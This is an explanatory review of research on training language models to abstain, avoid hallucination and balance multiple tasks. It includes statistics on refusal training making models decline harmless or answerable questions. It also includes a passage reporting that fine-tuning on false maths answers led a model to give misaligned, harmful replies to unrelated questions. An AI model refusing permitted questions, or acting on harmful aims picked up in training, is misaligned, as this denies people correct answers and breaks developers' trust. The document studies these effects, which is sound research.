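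Refusals fell in all four models that Shi and colleagues trained to reason. On a set of human-written unanswerable maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" 30 percent of the time before the training and 8 percent after it. They put the largest relative falls at more than 80 percent. Even before the training, though, no model refused more than about a fifth of the time on average over three test sets.

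Others have found the same pattern in more models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models' abstention on questions without a definite answer was 24 percent lower on average. Both had learned by imitating written reasoning, so the harm does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with models from six families. The reasoning versions again did worse at abstaining, relative to their success on answerable questions. They usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. A reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point improved abstention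 by 14.7 percent on average and made the reasoning 44 percent shorter.

Reasoning at length can reduce abstention even without changing a model's weights. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about items added to the video game *Minecraft* after the models' training data ends. Of 13 models that can answer with or without a reasoning phase, eight abstained significantly less often with it, by 14 percentage points on average, and none abstained more often. Instead, they more often answered that the item did not exist. This finding depends on counting such denials as errors, and it applies to answers from memory. When the models could read retrieved passages, the effect of reasoning varied by model.

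None of these tests shows whether reasoning training makes summaries less faithful, but Zahraei and colleagues provide some evidence. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the last training stage for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, had small and mixed effects on the gap they measured. Asking a model to reason before it summarised had a larger effect, widening the gap for Llama-3.1-70B from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

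### What laboratories disclose about their training

Published intermediate models, such as those for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, make it easiest to tell which stage of training causes a problem. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 stage by stage. Post-training improved abstention overall, but not on questions that leave out necessary context. The stage that trained on problems with checkable answers, however, lowered abstention.

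Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than others, but comparing finished products can't isolate the cause. As *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out, data, rewards and training method often change together, so "trained with reinforcement learning" describes a combination of changes. This may be why studies disagree. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one study in which training on example answers followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either alone increased it, and another in which reinforcement learning often increased it even after training on example answers.

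Some researchers combine factuality with other goals in a single reward. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes one such reward, by Chen and colleagues, which balances the accuracy of a long answer's claims against its detail and relevance. If the reward measured only accuracy, a model could score highly by writing very little.

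### Mixing in unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues' remedy was to replace 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had o3-mini edit ordinary problems, for instance by deleting a condition, and rewarded the reply "I don't know" on these. The table compares this with the same training on answerable problems alone. Accuracy is the average over five sets of answerable maths problems:

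| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Including a small share of unanswerable problems in training raised the three larger models' refusal rates well above their old levels and lowered their accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The smallest model's refusal rate hardly changed until the share reached 30 percent. When half the problems were unanswerable, accuracy fell by about 10 points in two of the larger models.

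The reward makes some loss of accuracy likely. If $u$ is the chance that a problem is unanswerable and $p$ is the model's chance of solving it when it is answerable, the expected reward is $(1-u)p$ for answering and $u$ for refusing. In ordinary reasoning training $u$ is always zero, so refusing is never rewarded. If one problem in ten is unanswerable and the model can't tell which, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever $0.9p < 0.1$, which covers any problem the model would solve less than one time in nine if it were answerable. A model can avoid this loss of accuracy only if it can recognise the unanswerable problems. In addition, about 13 percent of the edited problems in a reviewed sample were faulty, so the training will sometimes have rewarded a refusal where an answer existed.

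All the factual questions were unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, and all the answerable questions were about maths. A model could therefore score 100 percent on the factual questions by refusing every one, which seriously weakens what looks like the best evidence that the lesson extends beyond maths.

Liang and colleagues used the same data with a larger share of unanswerable problems, about 30 percent, and a penalty for refusing answerable ones. Their model, which has 3 billion weights, refused 68.1 percent of unanswerable questions and answered 57.2 percent of the others correctly. They conclude that it kept its ability to answer, because the model answered only 48.8 percent correctly before this training. But the same training without unanswerable problems raised that figure to 67.5 percent, so by the usual test for negative transfer, including them lowered accuracy by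 about 10 points. The model trained with unanswerable problems also refused a fifth of the answerable questions, while the one trained without them refused almost none.

The share of unanswerable problems in training does not reliably control how often a model refuses, either. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with 30 percent of the training questions unanswerable. When reinforcement learning began from the ordinary instruction-tuned model, the model refused 52.2 percent of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2 to 30.5 percent. When the model had first learned from 5,000 worked examples of searching, it refused only 1.8 percent.

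In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) propose a rule that may explain such extremes. If "I don't know" receives a reward of $b$, a correct answer receives $r$ and the model succeeds with probability $p$, answering has the higher expected reward when $pr > b$. Each training step favours the reply with the higher expected reward, so a small initial difference can grow until the model gives that reply almost every time. A model that solves 70 percent of problems, with $r = 1$, would drift towards constant refusal if $b$ were much above 0.70. In seven settings, including refusals on school maths, no run that started on the favourable side of this threshold collapsed.

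The rule fits another of Zhang and colleagues' results, from a test of fixed rewards for refusing. A model that had not first been trained on the worked examples refused 99.9 percent of the time with a reward of just 0.05. A model that hasn't been trained to search and rarely finds the right answer would earn more by refusing. After training on the examples, the model refused only 23.9 percent of the time with a reward of 0.20. A developer who uses Shi and colleagues' 10 percent mixture on a model with a different success rate should therefore expect a different result, and would need to test the model on answerable questions from every subject to notice if it refuses too much.

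## Can auxiliary examples teach a model false or unfamiliar facts?

An accurate auxiliary example can still make a model hallucinate more. Suppose a developer adds trivia questions to a summariser's training mixture, including "Where is Benedict?" with the correct answer "Hubbard County". A model that learned this in pretraining only practises recalling it, but one that didn't can lower its loss only by giving a specific name it has no grounds for, and it may start doing the same with other questions. Examples that train a model to check claims carry a different risk, because many contain a false statement that the model could learn instead of the correction.

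### Answers that the model did not already know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the first risk on Google's PaLM 2-S. To classify the facts, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. They labelled a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which happened for 36 percent of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on questions about other facts.

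The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped as accuracy peaked on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5 percent at the early stopping point and 25.8 percent after 50 passes. Between those two points, its accuracy on questions the original model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent.

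Gekhman and colleagues summarised their results in a linear equation. Write $k$ for the known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, and $u$ for the unknown ones, both as shares of the training set:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

If half the training facts are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6 percent, and one that has learned both halves should score about 36.4 percent. Learning the unknown facts thus lowers the score by about 4 points. Scores also fell on types of question that were not in the training data, but by less than half as much.

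The experiment used one model and one kind of task. Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well with many tasks, because each task has its own best stopping point. In joint training, a model might still be improving at summaries when the trivia questions begin to do harm.

### Spread to other tasks

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a newer model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it knew before training peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such decline.

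In joint training, unknown facts in one task can also harm other tasks. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They taught a model the facts about 2,000 of them in additional pretraining, then fine-tuned it on plain questions and on 12 reasoning tasks, such as working out whether two people studied in the same field. When they replaced the people in one reasoning task with people it had not learned about, accuracy also fell on the other tasks, more on plain questions than on the other reasoning tasks.

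To see what the harm follows, they wrote new versions of each reasoning task that varied its wording and its meaning separately:

| Test task, compared with the task that had unknown facts | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

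Shared wording mattered far more than shared meaning, so two tasks that a developer considers unrelated could interfere if their prompts use the same phrases. By default, these models were trained for only three passes through the data, so a short run isn't necessarily safe.

### Guessing or overwriting

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of answering without grounds. Kaplan and colleagues argue instead that new facts disturb stored facts about similar names. To test this, they taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. With a million places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, but the codes never lowered it by more than 4. Names that combined realistic parts with codes lowered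 accuracy by an amount in between.

A general habit of guessing should have developed equally in both cases, so the result is good evidence that similar names interfere with each other. It doesn't quite rule out learned guessing, because a question about a random code looks very different from a question about Milan, and the model could have learned to guess only when it sees a code.

Both groups found ways to reduce the harm. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy. They then trained it on all the facts, with a penalty for departing from the copy's output probabilities. This method, self-distillation, cut the loss on known facts from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Training only the attention layers, which carry information between words, also protected the known facts, but the model then learned almost none of the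 new ones. Dang and colleagues trained the model on unknown facts and finished with known ones, which made up 20 percent of the data. This nearly restored accuracy on plain questions and worked better than shuffling the same known facts in throughout, although mixing usually does less harm than training in sequence.

Ordinary instruction data seems to do much less damage than these controlled mixtures. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 general instructions, accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0 to 79.5 percent. The larger loss they emphasise, 7.4 points, is measured from the highest accuracy any of their runs reached. With self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85.2 percent, above the starting point.

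### Removing what the model cannot recall

A developer can also change the training answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each answer in a set of 3,468 conversations into claims. For each factual claim, they asked the untrained model five questions, each of them twice. They kept the claim if answers to at least two of the questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. A second model then rewrote each training answer without the rejected claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left. About 79 percent of the factual claims survived.

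Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the rewritten answers and asked it for biographies of 500 people. Compared with fine-tuning on the original answers, this raised the share of claims supported by Wikipedia from 36.0 to 56.2 percent and the number of refusals from 4 to 252. Supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Unsupported claims, calculated from these figures, fell by more than three quarters, from about 9,000 to 2,000. The researchers also report a score that counts every refusal as fully supported. It rose from 34.1 to 76.4, about twice the rise in the share of supported claims.

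An older method in the same comparison is more likely to have improved the answers themselves. It deletes claims to which the untrained model gives a low probability. The resulting model refused only three biographies and made 5,043 supported claims, almost as many as after ordinary fine-tuning. By the same calculation, its unsupported claims fell by about a third, to 6,100.

Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training answers while keeping the number of refusals in the training data at 302:

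| Known claims, as a share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one whose other answers contained no unknown claims refused often. Training a model to state things it can't recall seems to cancel much of what it learns from examples of refusing. The models trained on answers with 50 percent known claims and with none had nearly the same refusal rate, so removing half of the unfamiliar claims might achieve very little. This comparison covers one model and one dataset, and the answers with more known claims were also longer.

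### Training the model to decline

Refusal training keeps the unfamiliar questions but changes their answers. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the two stages of a widely used version, R-Tuning. The developer first finds the questions the model answers wrongly, then trains it to answer them with a phrase such as "I don't know". These questions have answers, unlike the deliberately unanswerable problems used in reasoning training, and another model might answer them correctly.

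Gekhman and colleagues tried refusal training on a dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Accuracy rose from 43.0 percent on all questions to 61.8 percent on the 58.7 percent that the model still answered. Out of all questions, it answered $0.587 \times 0.618$, or 36.3 percent, correctly and 22.4 percent wrongly, compared with 43.0 and 57.0 percent after ordinary training. Refusal training did not add knowledge, and it made the model withhold some answers that would have been correct. It did make long training safer, since accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8 percent after 50 passes.

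*KARL* (2026) notes that such training often makes models refuse harmless questions, and that developers must create new labels for each model because models know different things. The refusals can also depend on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

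Refusal training may also interfere with other training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that teaching a model to refuse unsafe requests before teaching it to refuse unfamiliar questions substantially reduced its general ability and its correct answers, while the reverse order preserved both.

### Errors inside checking examples

In an ordinary fact-checking example, the false claim is part of the input and the loss covers only the verdict, so the training step doesn't directly make the model more likely to write the claim. It would if the loss also covered the input, or if someone had labelled the false claim as true.

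Training a model on false answers can also affect its behaviour on unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to maths problems, then asked it unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment, meaning harmful aims or values. Misaligned replies made up 4 percent of the total after training on mildly wrong answers and over 60 percent after training on the most absurd ones. When answering in their own words, the models gave wrong answers, but in multiple-choice tests they still gave the right answer a higher probability.

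The researchers then changed single facts from recent news. Across 12 facts, misalignment was greater when the model's internal values still favoured the truth more strongly (correlation 0.96 on one set of questions). A safety filter flagged at most 2.2 percent of the examples in any of these false-fact datasets, so developers could not rely on such a filter to catch them.

All of that training data presented false answers as correct. Training on falsehoods labelled as false appears to have the opposite effect. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) reports that training on false claims paired with corrections made several models more truthful without harming their general abilities. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on examples of correcting false information in questions raised its correction rate from 9 to 100 percent,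 with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The risk of teaching a model false facts is greatest when it has to write the error as part of its training answer.

### The VeriFY method

That situation arises in VeriFY, the self-checking method of *Do I Really Know?*. Each training example is a written record, or trace, with these stages:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model writes a checking question, for instance by rewording the original.
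3. The model answers the checking question without seeing its first answer.
4. The model answers the original question again, this time with the checking question and its answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the first and second answers agree.
6. The trace ends with the answer if they agree and with a refusal if they don't.

The researchers built traces from the training questions of TriviaQA, a large trivia collection. They kept a trace only if the two answers agreed and the first was right, or the two disagreed and the first was wrong. The smaller model then learned to produce the whole trace, including the checking question and the verdict.

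Traces that end in a refusal always contain at least one wrong answer, and ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to write it. VeriFY therefore leaves such stages out of the loss. Write $s_j$ for stage $j$, $x$ for the question, and $H_j = 1$ if the stage contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. The loss, which the researchers call minimal masking, is

$$L = -\sum_{j:\,H_j = 0} \log p(s_j \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{j-1})$$

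The model still conditions on the wrong answers, which appear among the earlier stages to the right of the bar, so it learns to respond to an error but not to produce it. In *Mask-DPO* (2025), which applies a similar idea to preference training, the model learns only from the correct sentences of the better answer and the incorrect sentences of the worse one.

One of the published traces asks who was president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared, in 1950:

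| Stage | Content | Error? | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First answer | Eisenhower | Yes | No |
| 2. Checking question | Which US leader held office in the year *Peanuts* first appeared? | No | Yes |
| 3. Checking answer | Truman | No | Yes |
| 4. Second answer | Truman | No | Yes |
| 5. Verdict | The two answers disagree | No | Yes |
| 6. Outcome | The model declines to answer | No | Yes |

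If $\ell_j$ is the loss on stage $j$, ordinary fine-tuning would minimise $\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_6$, and the masked loss drops $\ell_1$. A stricter version, span masking, drops every stage up to and including the last error. Here both versions would drop only $\ell_1$, but if the second answer had also been wrong, span masking would drop the first four stages and minimal masking only stages 1 and 4.

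The trace also shows weaknesses in VeriFY. The model has found the right answer by stage 4 but is trained to decline anyway, so it learns to withhold doubtful answers rather than correct them. VeriFY also never trains on questions where the model gives the same wrong answer twice, because the researchers discard those traces. A model that consistently gives the same false answer would pass its own check. The checking answer is independent of the first answer only when the researchers create the data. In use, the model writes the checking answer after its first answer and may repeat it.

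### Results with and without masking

The abstract of *Do I Really Know?* reports 9.7 to 53.3 percent fewer false answers, with recall only 0.4 to 5.7 percent lower. The paper's detailed TriviaQA results don't match those ranges. Across eight models, the two masked versions cut false answers by 32 to 76 percent and lowered the share of questions answered correctly by 1.1 to 6.2 points. The results for two of the models, in percent of all questions, were:

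| Training | Gemma-2-9B, correct | Gemma-2-9B, false | Gemma-2-9B, declined | Llama-3.2-3B, correct | Llama-3.2-3B, false | Llama-3.2-3B, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 | 63.5 | 21.4 | 15.2 |
| Refusal training | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 | 54.3 | 11.4 | 34.3 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 22.9 | 60.5 | 14.9 | 24.6 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 62.3 | 12.4 | 25.2 |
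| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 62.4 | 12.7 | 24.9 |

For Gemma, VeriFY without masking clearly did better than refusal training, with slightly fewer false answers and 6.2 points more correct ones. Minimal masking preserved another 3.8 points of correct answers but produced 3.1 points more false ones. For Llama, minimal masking produced more correct answers and fewer false ones than no masking. It preserved more correct answers than no masking in all eight models, but produced fewer false answers in only three.

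This is not what we would expect if the main danger of unmasked training were teaching the model false facts. The researchers suggest that training on unmasked errors does reinforce them, and cite the larger number of unnecessary refusals as a sign. They could be right, because in the training traces a refusal always follows a wrong first answer. A model that has learned to write more wrong first answers would then refuse more often instead of giving more false final answers. The researchers could test this by comparing the first answers of the masked and unmasked models, but they report only the final ones.

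Part of the benefit is available without training. The researchers sampled several more answers from the original Gemma model and had it decline when fewer than half agreed with its usual answer. It then answered 74.0 percent of questions correctly and 11.3 percent falsely, close to the results of VeriFY with masking. The same procedure failed on the small Llama model, which answered only 32.1 percent correctly and declined most of the rest.

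### Knowledge or silence

To compare models that may decline, the researchers use precision and recall. Let $C$ be the share of questions that the trained model answers correctly, $X$ the share that it answers wrongly, and $R^-$ the share that it declines although the original model answered them correctly. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{C}{C + X} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C}{C + R^-}$$

For Gemma-2-9B with minimal masking, $R^-$ is 4.8. Precision is $74.3 / (74.3 + 9.7)$, or 88.5 percent, and recall is $74.3 / (74.3 + 4.8)$, or 93.9 percent. Refusal training has higher precision, at 90.3 percent, but lower recall, at 82.8 percent. Recall alone can understate the damage, because an answer that changes from right to wrong lowers precision but does not count as a refusal in the recall formula.

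By this accounting, the gain comes almost entirely from refusals. With minimal masking, Gemma's false answers fell by 12.3 points and its correct answers by 2.7, while its refusals rose by 15.1. No version of VeriFY increased the number of correct answers in any of the eight models. Since $C$ and $R^-$ add up to 79.1 and the original model answered 77.0 percent of the questions correctly, at least 2.1 percent of the questions must have become correct, but a larger number were no longer correct.

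However, the trained model chose which questions to decline better than chance. If the original model had declined the same additional share of questions at random, it would have lost about 11.7 points of correct answers and only 3.4 points of false ones. The training improved the model's ability to distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. That is valuable when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, but it would be misleading to call it an increase in factual knowledge.

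The ability carries over only partly to harder questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the same Gemma model answered 37.0 percent of questions correctly and 46.7 percent wrongly before training, and 30.2 percent correctly and 23.7 percent wrongly afterward. After training, 44 percent of the answers it gave were still wrong.

Self-checking also doesn't transfer easily from one kind of model to another. When the researchers trained Gemma-2-9B on traces from Qwen2.5-7B, it declined only 1.5 percent of TriviaQA questions, and its precision was 79.9 percent, barely above the original 77.8. Traces from the smaller Gemma-2-2B worked much better, with a precision of 85.6 percent. A developer who adds someone else's self-checking examples to a training mixture may therefore get a model that imitates the checking and then answers anyway.

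## Can a different training method remove the conflict?

If joint training hurts a task, a developer can change how many examples each task supplies, how much each task's loss counts, how the gradients combine at each step, or which weights each task trains. The first three changes keep every weight shared. Giving tasks their own weights removes some of the conflict, but also some of the sharing that was supposed to help.

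### Mixing the data

Suppose a developer has 90,000 example summaries and 10,000 fact-checks. Proportional mixing draws from each set according to its size, and equal mixing draws half of the examples from each. Temperature-scaled mixing falls in between. If task $i$ has $n_i$ examples and the temperature is $T$, the task's share of the training examples is

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/T}}$$

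A temperature of 1 gives proportional mixing, and a very high temperature comes close to equal mixing. At $T = 2$ the shares follow the square roots of the set sizes, which are 300 and 100. In a run of 100,000 examples, the model would see:

| Mixing | Summaries | Passes through the summaries | Fact-checks | Passes through the fact-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 90,000 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
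| Temperature 2 | 75,000 | 0.8 | 25,000 | 2.5 |
| Equal | 50,000 | 0.6 | 50,000 | 5.0 |

Equal mixing gives fact-checking more influence, but it repeats each fact-checking example five times and leaves out almost half of the summaries. Repetition makes memorising more likely, and Gekhman and colleagues found that unfamiliar facts did most of their damage in later passes over the training data.

Results also depend on how examples are grouped into batches, the sets used for each training step. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *PiKE* that pretraining worked better when every batch contained all the tasks than when each batch came from a single task. Their method also adjusts each task's share of the examples during training, giving more to tasks with large gradients and fewer to tasks with noisy gradients. In a model with 1 billion weights trained on English and Hindi, this raised average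 accuracy by 7.1 percent. But when Wu, Samanta and colleagues favoured tasks with large gradients in reinforcement learning, average scores fell, so favouring these tasks may not help outside pretraining.

### Weighting the losses

A developer can get the same balance without repeating examples by multiplying a task's loss by a weight. With proportional mixing and a weight of 3 on fact-checking, the joint loss is $0.9\,L_{\text{sum}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{check}}$, which has the same three-to-one ratio as temperature 2.

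Adaptive methods change these weights during training. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) describes Dynamic Weight Average, which gives more weight to tasks whose loss has been falling more slowly. If the summarising loss falls from 2.00 to 1.90 while the fact-checking loss falls from 0.60 to 0.30, summarising gets the larger weight. This can backfire when a task's loss has stopped falling because the model has little left to learn. The paper also notes that drawing the weights at random at every step can work surprisingly well, which suggests that tracking each task's progress may not be what makes adaptive weights useful.

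Changing the weights often just moves the loss from one task to another, as in Larsson and colleagues' fact-checking experiments.

### Changing the gradients

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that acts directly on the conflict. At each training step, it computes a separate gradient for each task. If two gradients have a negative dot product, it removes from each the part that opposes the other; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. With more than two tasks, it goes through the pairs in random order. It then adds up the resulting gradients.

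For the earlier example, with $g_1 = (3, 1)$, $g_2 = (-2, 1)$ and a dot product of $-5$, the projected gradients are

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2 = (3, 1) + (-2, 1) = (1, 2)$$

$$g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2}\, g_1 = (-2, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3, 1) = (-0.5, 1.5)$$

Their sum is $(0.5, 3.5)$. A small step of size $r$ in this direction cuts loss 1 by about $5r$ and loss 2 by about $2.5r$, whereas ordinary joint training did not reduce loss 2.

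The sum also equals $1.5\,g_1 + 2\,g_2$, so projection here amounts to choosing new task weights at every step. Other gradient methods choose different ones:

| Method | Combined gradient | Weights on $g_1$ and $g_2$ | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 2) | 1 and 1 | $-5r$ | 0 |
| Projection | (0.5, 3.5) | 1.5 and 2 | $-5r$ | $-2.5r$ |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | 0.4 and 0.6 | $-r$ | $-r$ |
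| Projection of $g_2$ only | (2.5, 2.5) | 1.5 and 1 | $-10r$ | $+2.5r$ |

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients. One-sided projection protects one task by altering only the other task's gradient. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this method to keep a user's training data from undoing a model's safety training. One-sided projection would also suit a developer who cares only about summaries. With summarising as task 1, the step improves summarising by the same $10r$ as training on it alone, but makes fact-checking worse.

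Part of projection's gain in the table comes from its combined gradient being longer than the plain sum. If that gradient were shortened to the same length, it would cut loss 1 by about $3.2r$ and loss 2 by about $1.6r$. The total is slightly less than the plain sum's $5r$, so projection mainly spreads the progress more evenly between the two losses.

Projection also can't create a solution that the trainable weights don't allow. In the earlier example where only $x$ could change, the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions. Projection would reduce both to zero, and training would stop before either task improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider exact opposition unlikely in practice, since each step uses a random sample of examples. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that the random order of the pairs matters a lot,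 which suggests that removing the conflicting part is not always right. Its own method chooses the direction near the average gradient that most helps the task making the least progress.

Yu and colleagues expected conflict between gradients to be harmful only when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply, so that a step overshoots. They tested projection on images and reinforcement learning, where it improved performance by more than 30 percentage points on some tasks.

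### The case for well-tuned fixed weights

The most serious objection to these methods is that developers can get the same results by choosing fixed weights carefully. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate from English into French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10 to 90 percent and got a trade-off curve, along which one language could improve only if the other got worse. They then tried five of the methods, including projection and MGDA, and all the results lay on the curve that fixed shares had produced.

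In most runs, the task weights these methods chose hardly changed during training, so they were effectively fixed. When Romanian, which made up only 1.5 percent of the available examples, replaced Chinese, a fixed split of about 30/70 beat every special method on both languages. Neither proportional nor equal mixing would have given that split.

Computing a gradient for each task with MGDA also slowed training from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A larger model with fixed task weights, which had 187 million parameters instead of 120 million, trained at about the same speed and did better on both languages. A developer with spare computing power may therefore do better to use it on a larger model.

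Xin and colleagues suspect that earlier studies compared new methods with poorly tuned baselines. Results varied six to seven times as much across only three learning rates as across random seeds. Researchers who repeat each run with several seeds can therefore still mistake better tuning for a better method.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion without tuning the task weights. They added up the losses and used ordinary safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping early or penalising large model weights. No special method consistently did better on their image and reinforcement learning benchmarks. They suggest that the special methods work partly by reducing overfitting. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) also found that tuning the fixed weights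 was important and that gradient conflict correlated little with final performance.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that fixed weights can't, in general, reach every good trade-off. Suppose training could produce three models, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two tasks. A developer might well prefer the balanced third model. But if the weights add up to 1, its weighted loss is always 0.6, and one of the other two always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. Minimising the weighted loss therefore never selects the balanced model. The paper isn't intended as a refutation of Xin and colleagues, and *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* reports that this problem did not arise in its experiments.

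The objection doesn't show that fixed weights remove negative transfer, because every point on a trade-off curve can be worse than two models trained separately. If special methods only reach other points on the same curve, neither approach has removed the conflict.

### Gradient methods in language models

Xin and colleagues used small translation models, so their results may not carry over to fine-tuning a large pretrained one. The best recent test is by Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*. They translated 1,630 instruction and reasoning examples into eight languages and treated each language as a task. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks in those languages:

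| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Balanced batches | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 38.8 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 43.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 63.4 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 68.4 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 69.2 |

Projection, MGDA and the conflict-averse method all beat balanced batches in every model, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. They also reversed the small losses that ordinary fine-tuning caused in the Qwen models. This is good evidence that gradient methods can help language models, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the comparison is with equal shares, not tuned ones. The eight sets of examples also have the same content, so these tasks may be easier to reconcile than writing and checking.

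Storing a full gradient for every task takes a lot of memory, so Hoang and colleagues applied each method to one block of weights at a time. For the larger Qwen model, this used 61.3 gigabytes, compared with 85.9 for the whole model at once and 60.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. The size of the blocks made little difference to the scores.

Projection can help only if the tasks' gradients conflict. In the pretraining experiments of *PiKE*, gradients from different languages and subjects rarely conflicted, and projection did about as well as plain mixing. But in Cai and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, conflict was common and removing it helped. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes multi-task methods as largely untested in reinforcement learning for language models, so there are few similar studies to compare with theirs. A developer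 who measures the gradients and finds no conflict can rule out projection. Finding conflict is less informative, because Lin and colleagues showed that it predicts damage poorly.

### Separate, routed and merged weights

The simplest way to stop tasks competing for the same weights is to train one adapter per task and load the right one for each request. This prevents interference, but training on one task can no longer improve performance on another. The system also has to identify which task each request belongs to.

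Routed adapters are a compromise. Each layer has several adapters, called experts, and a small router decides how much each one contributes to a given input $x$:

$$h = Wx + \sum_k \alpha_k(x)\, A_k B_k\, x$$

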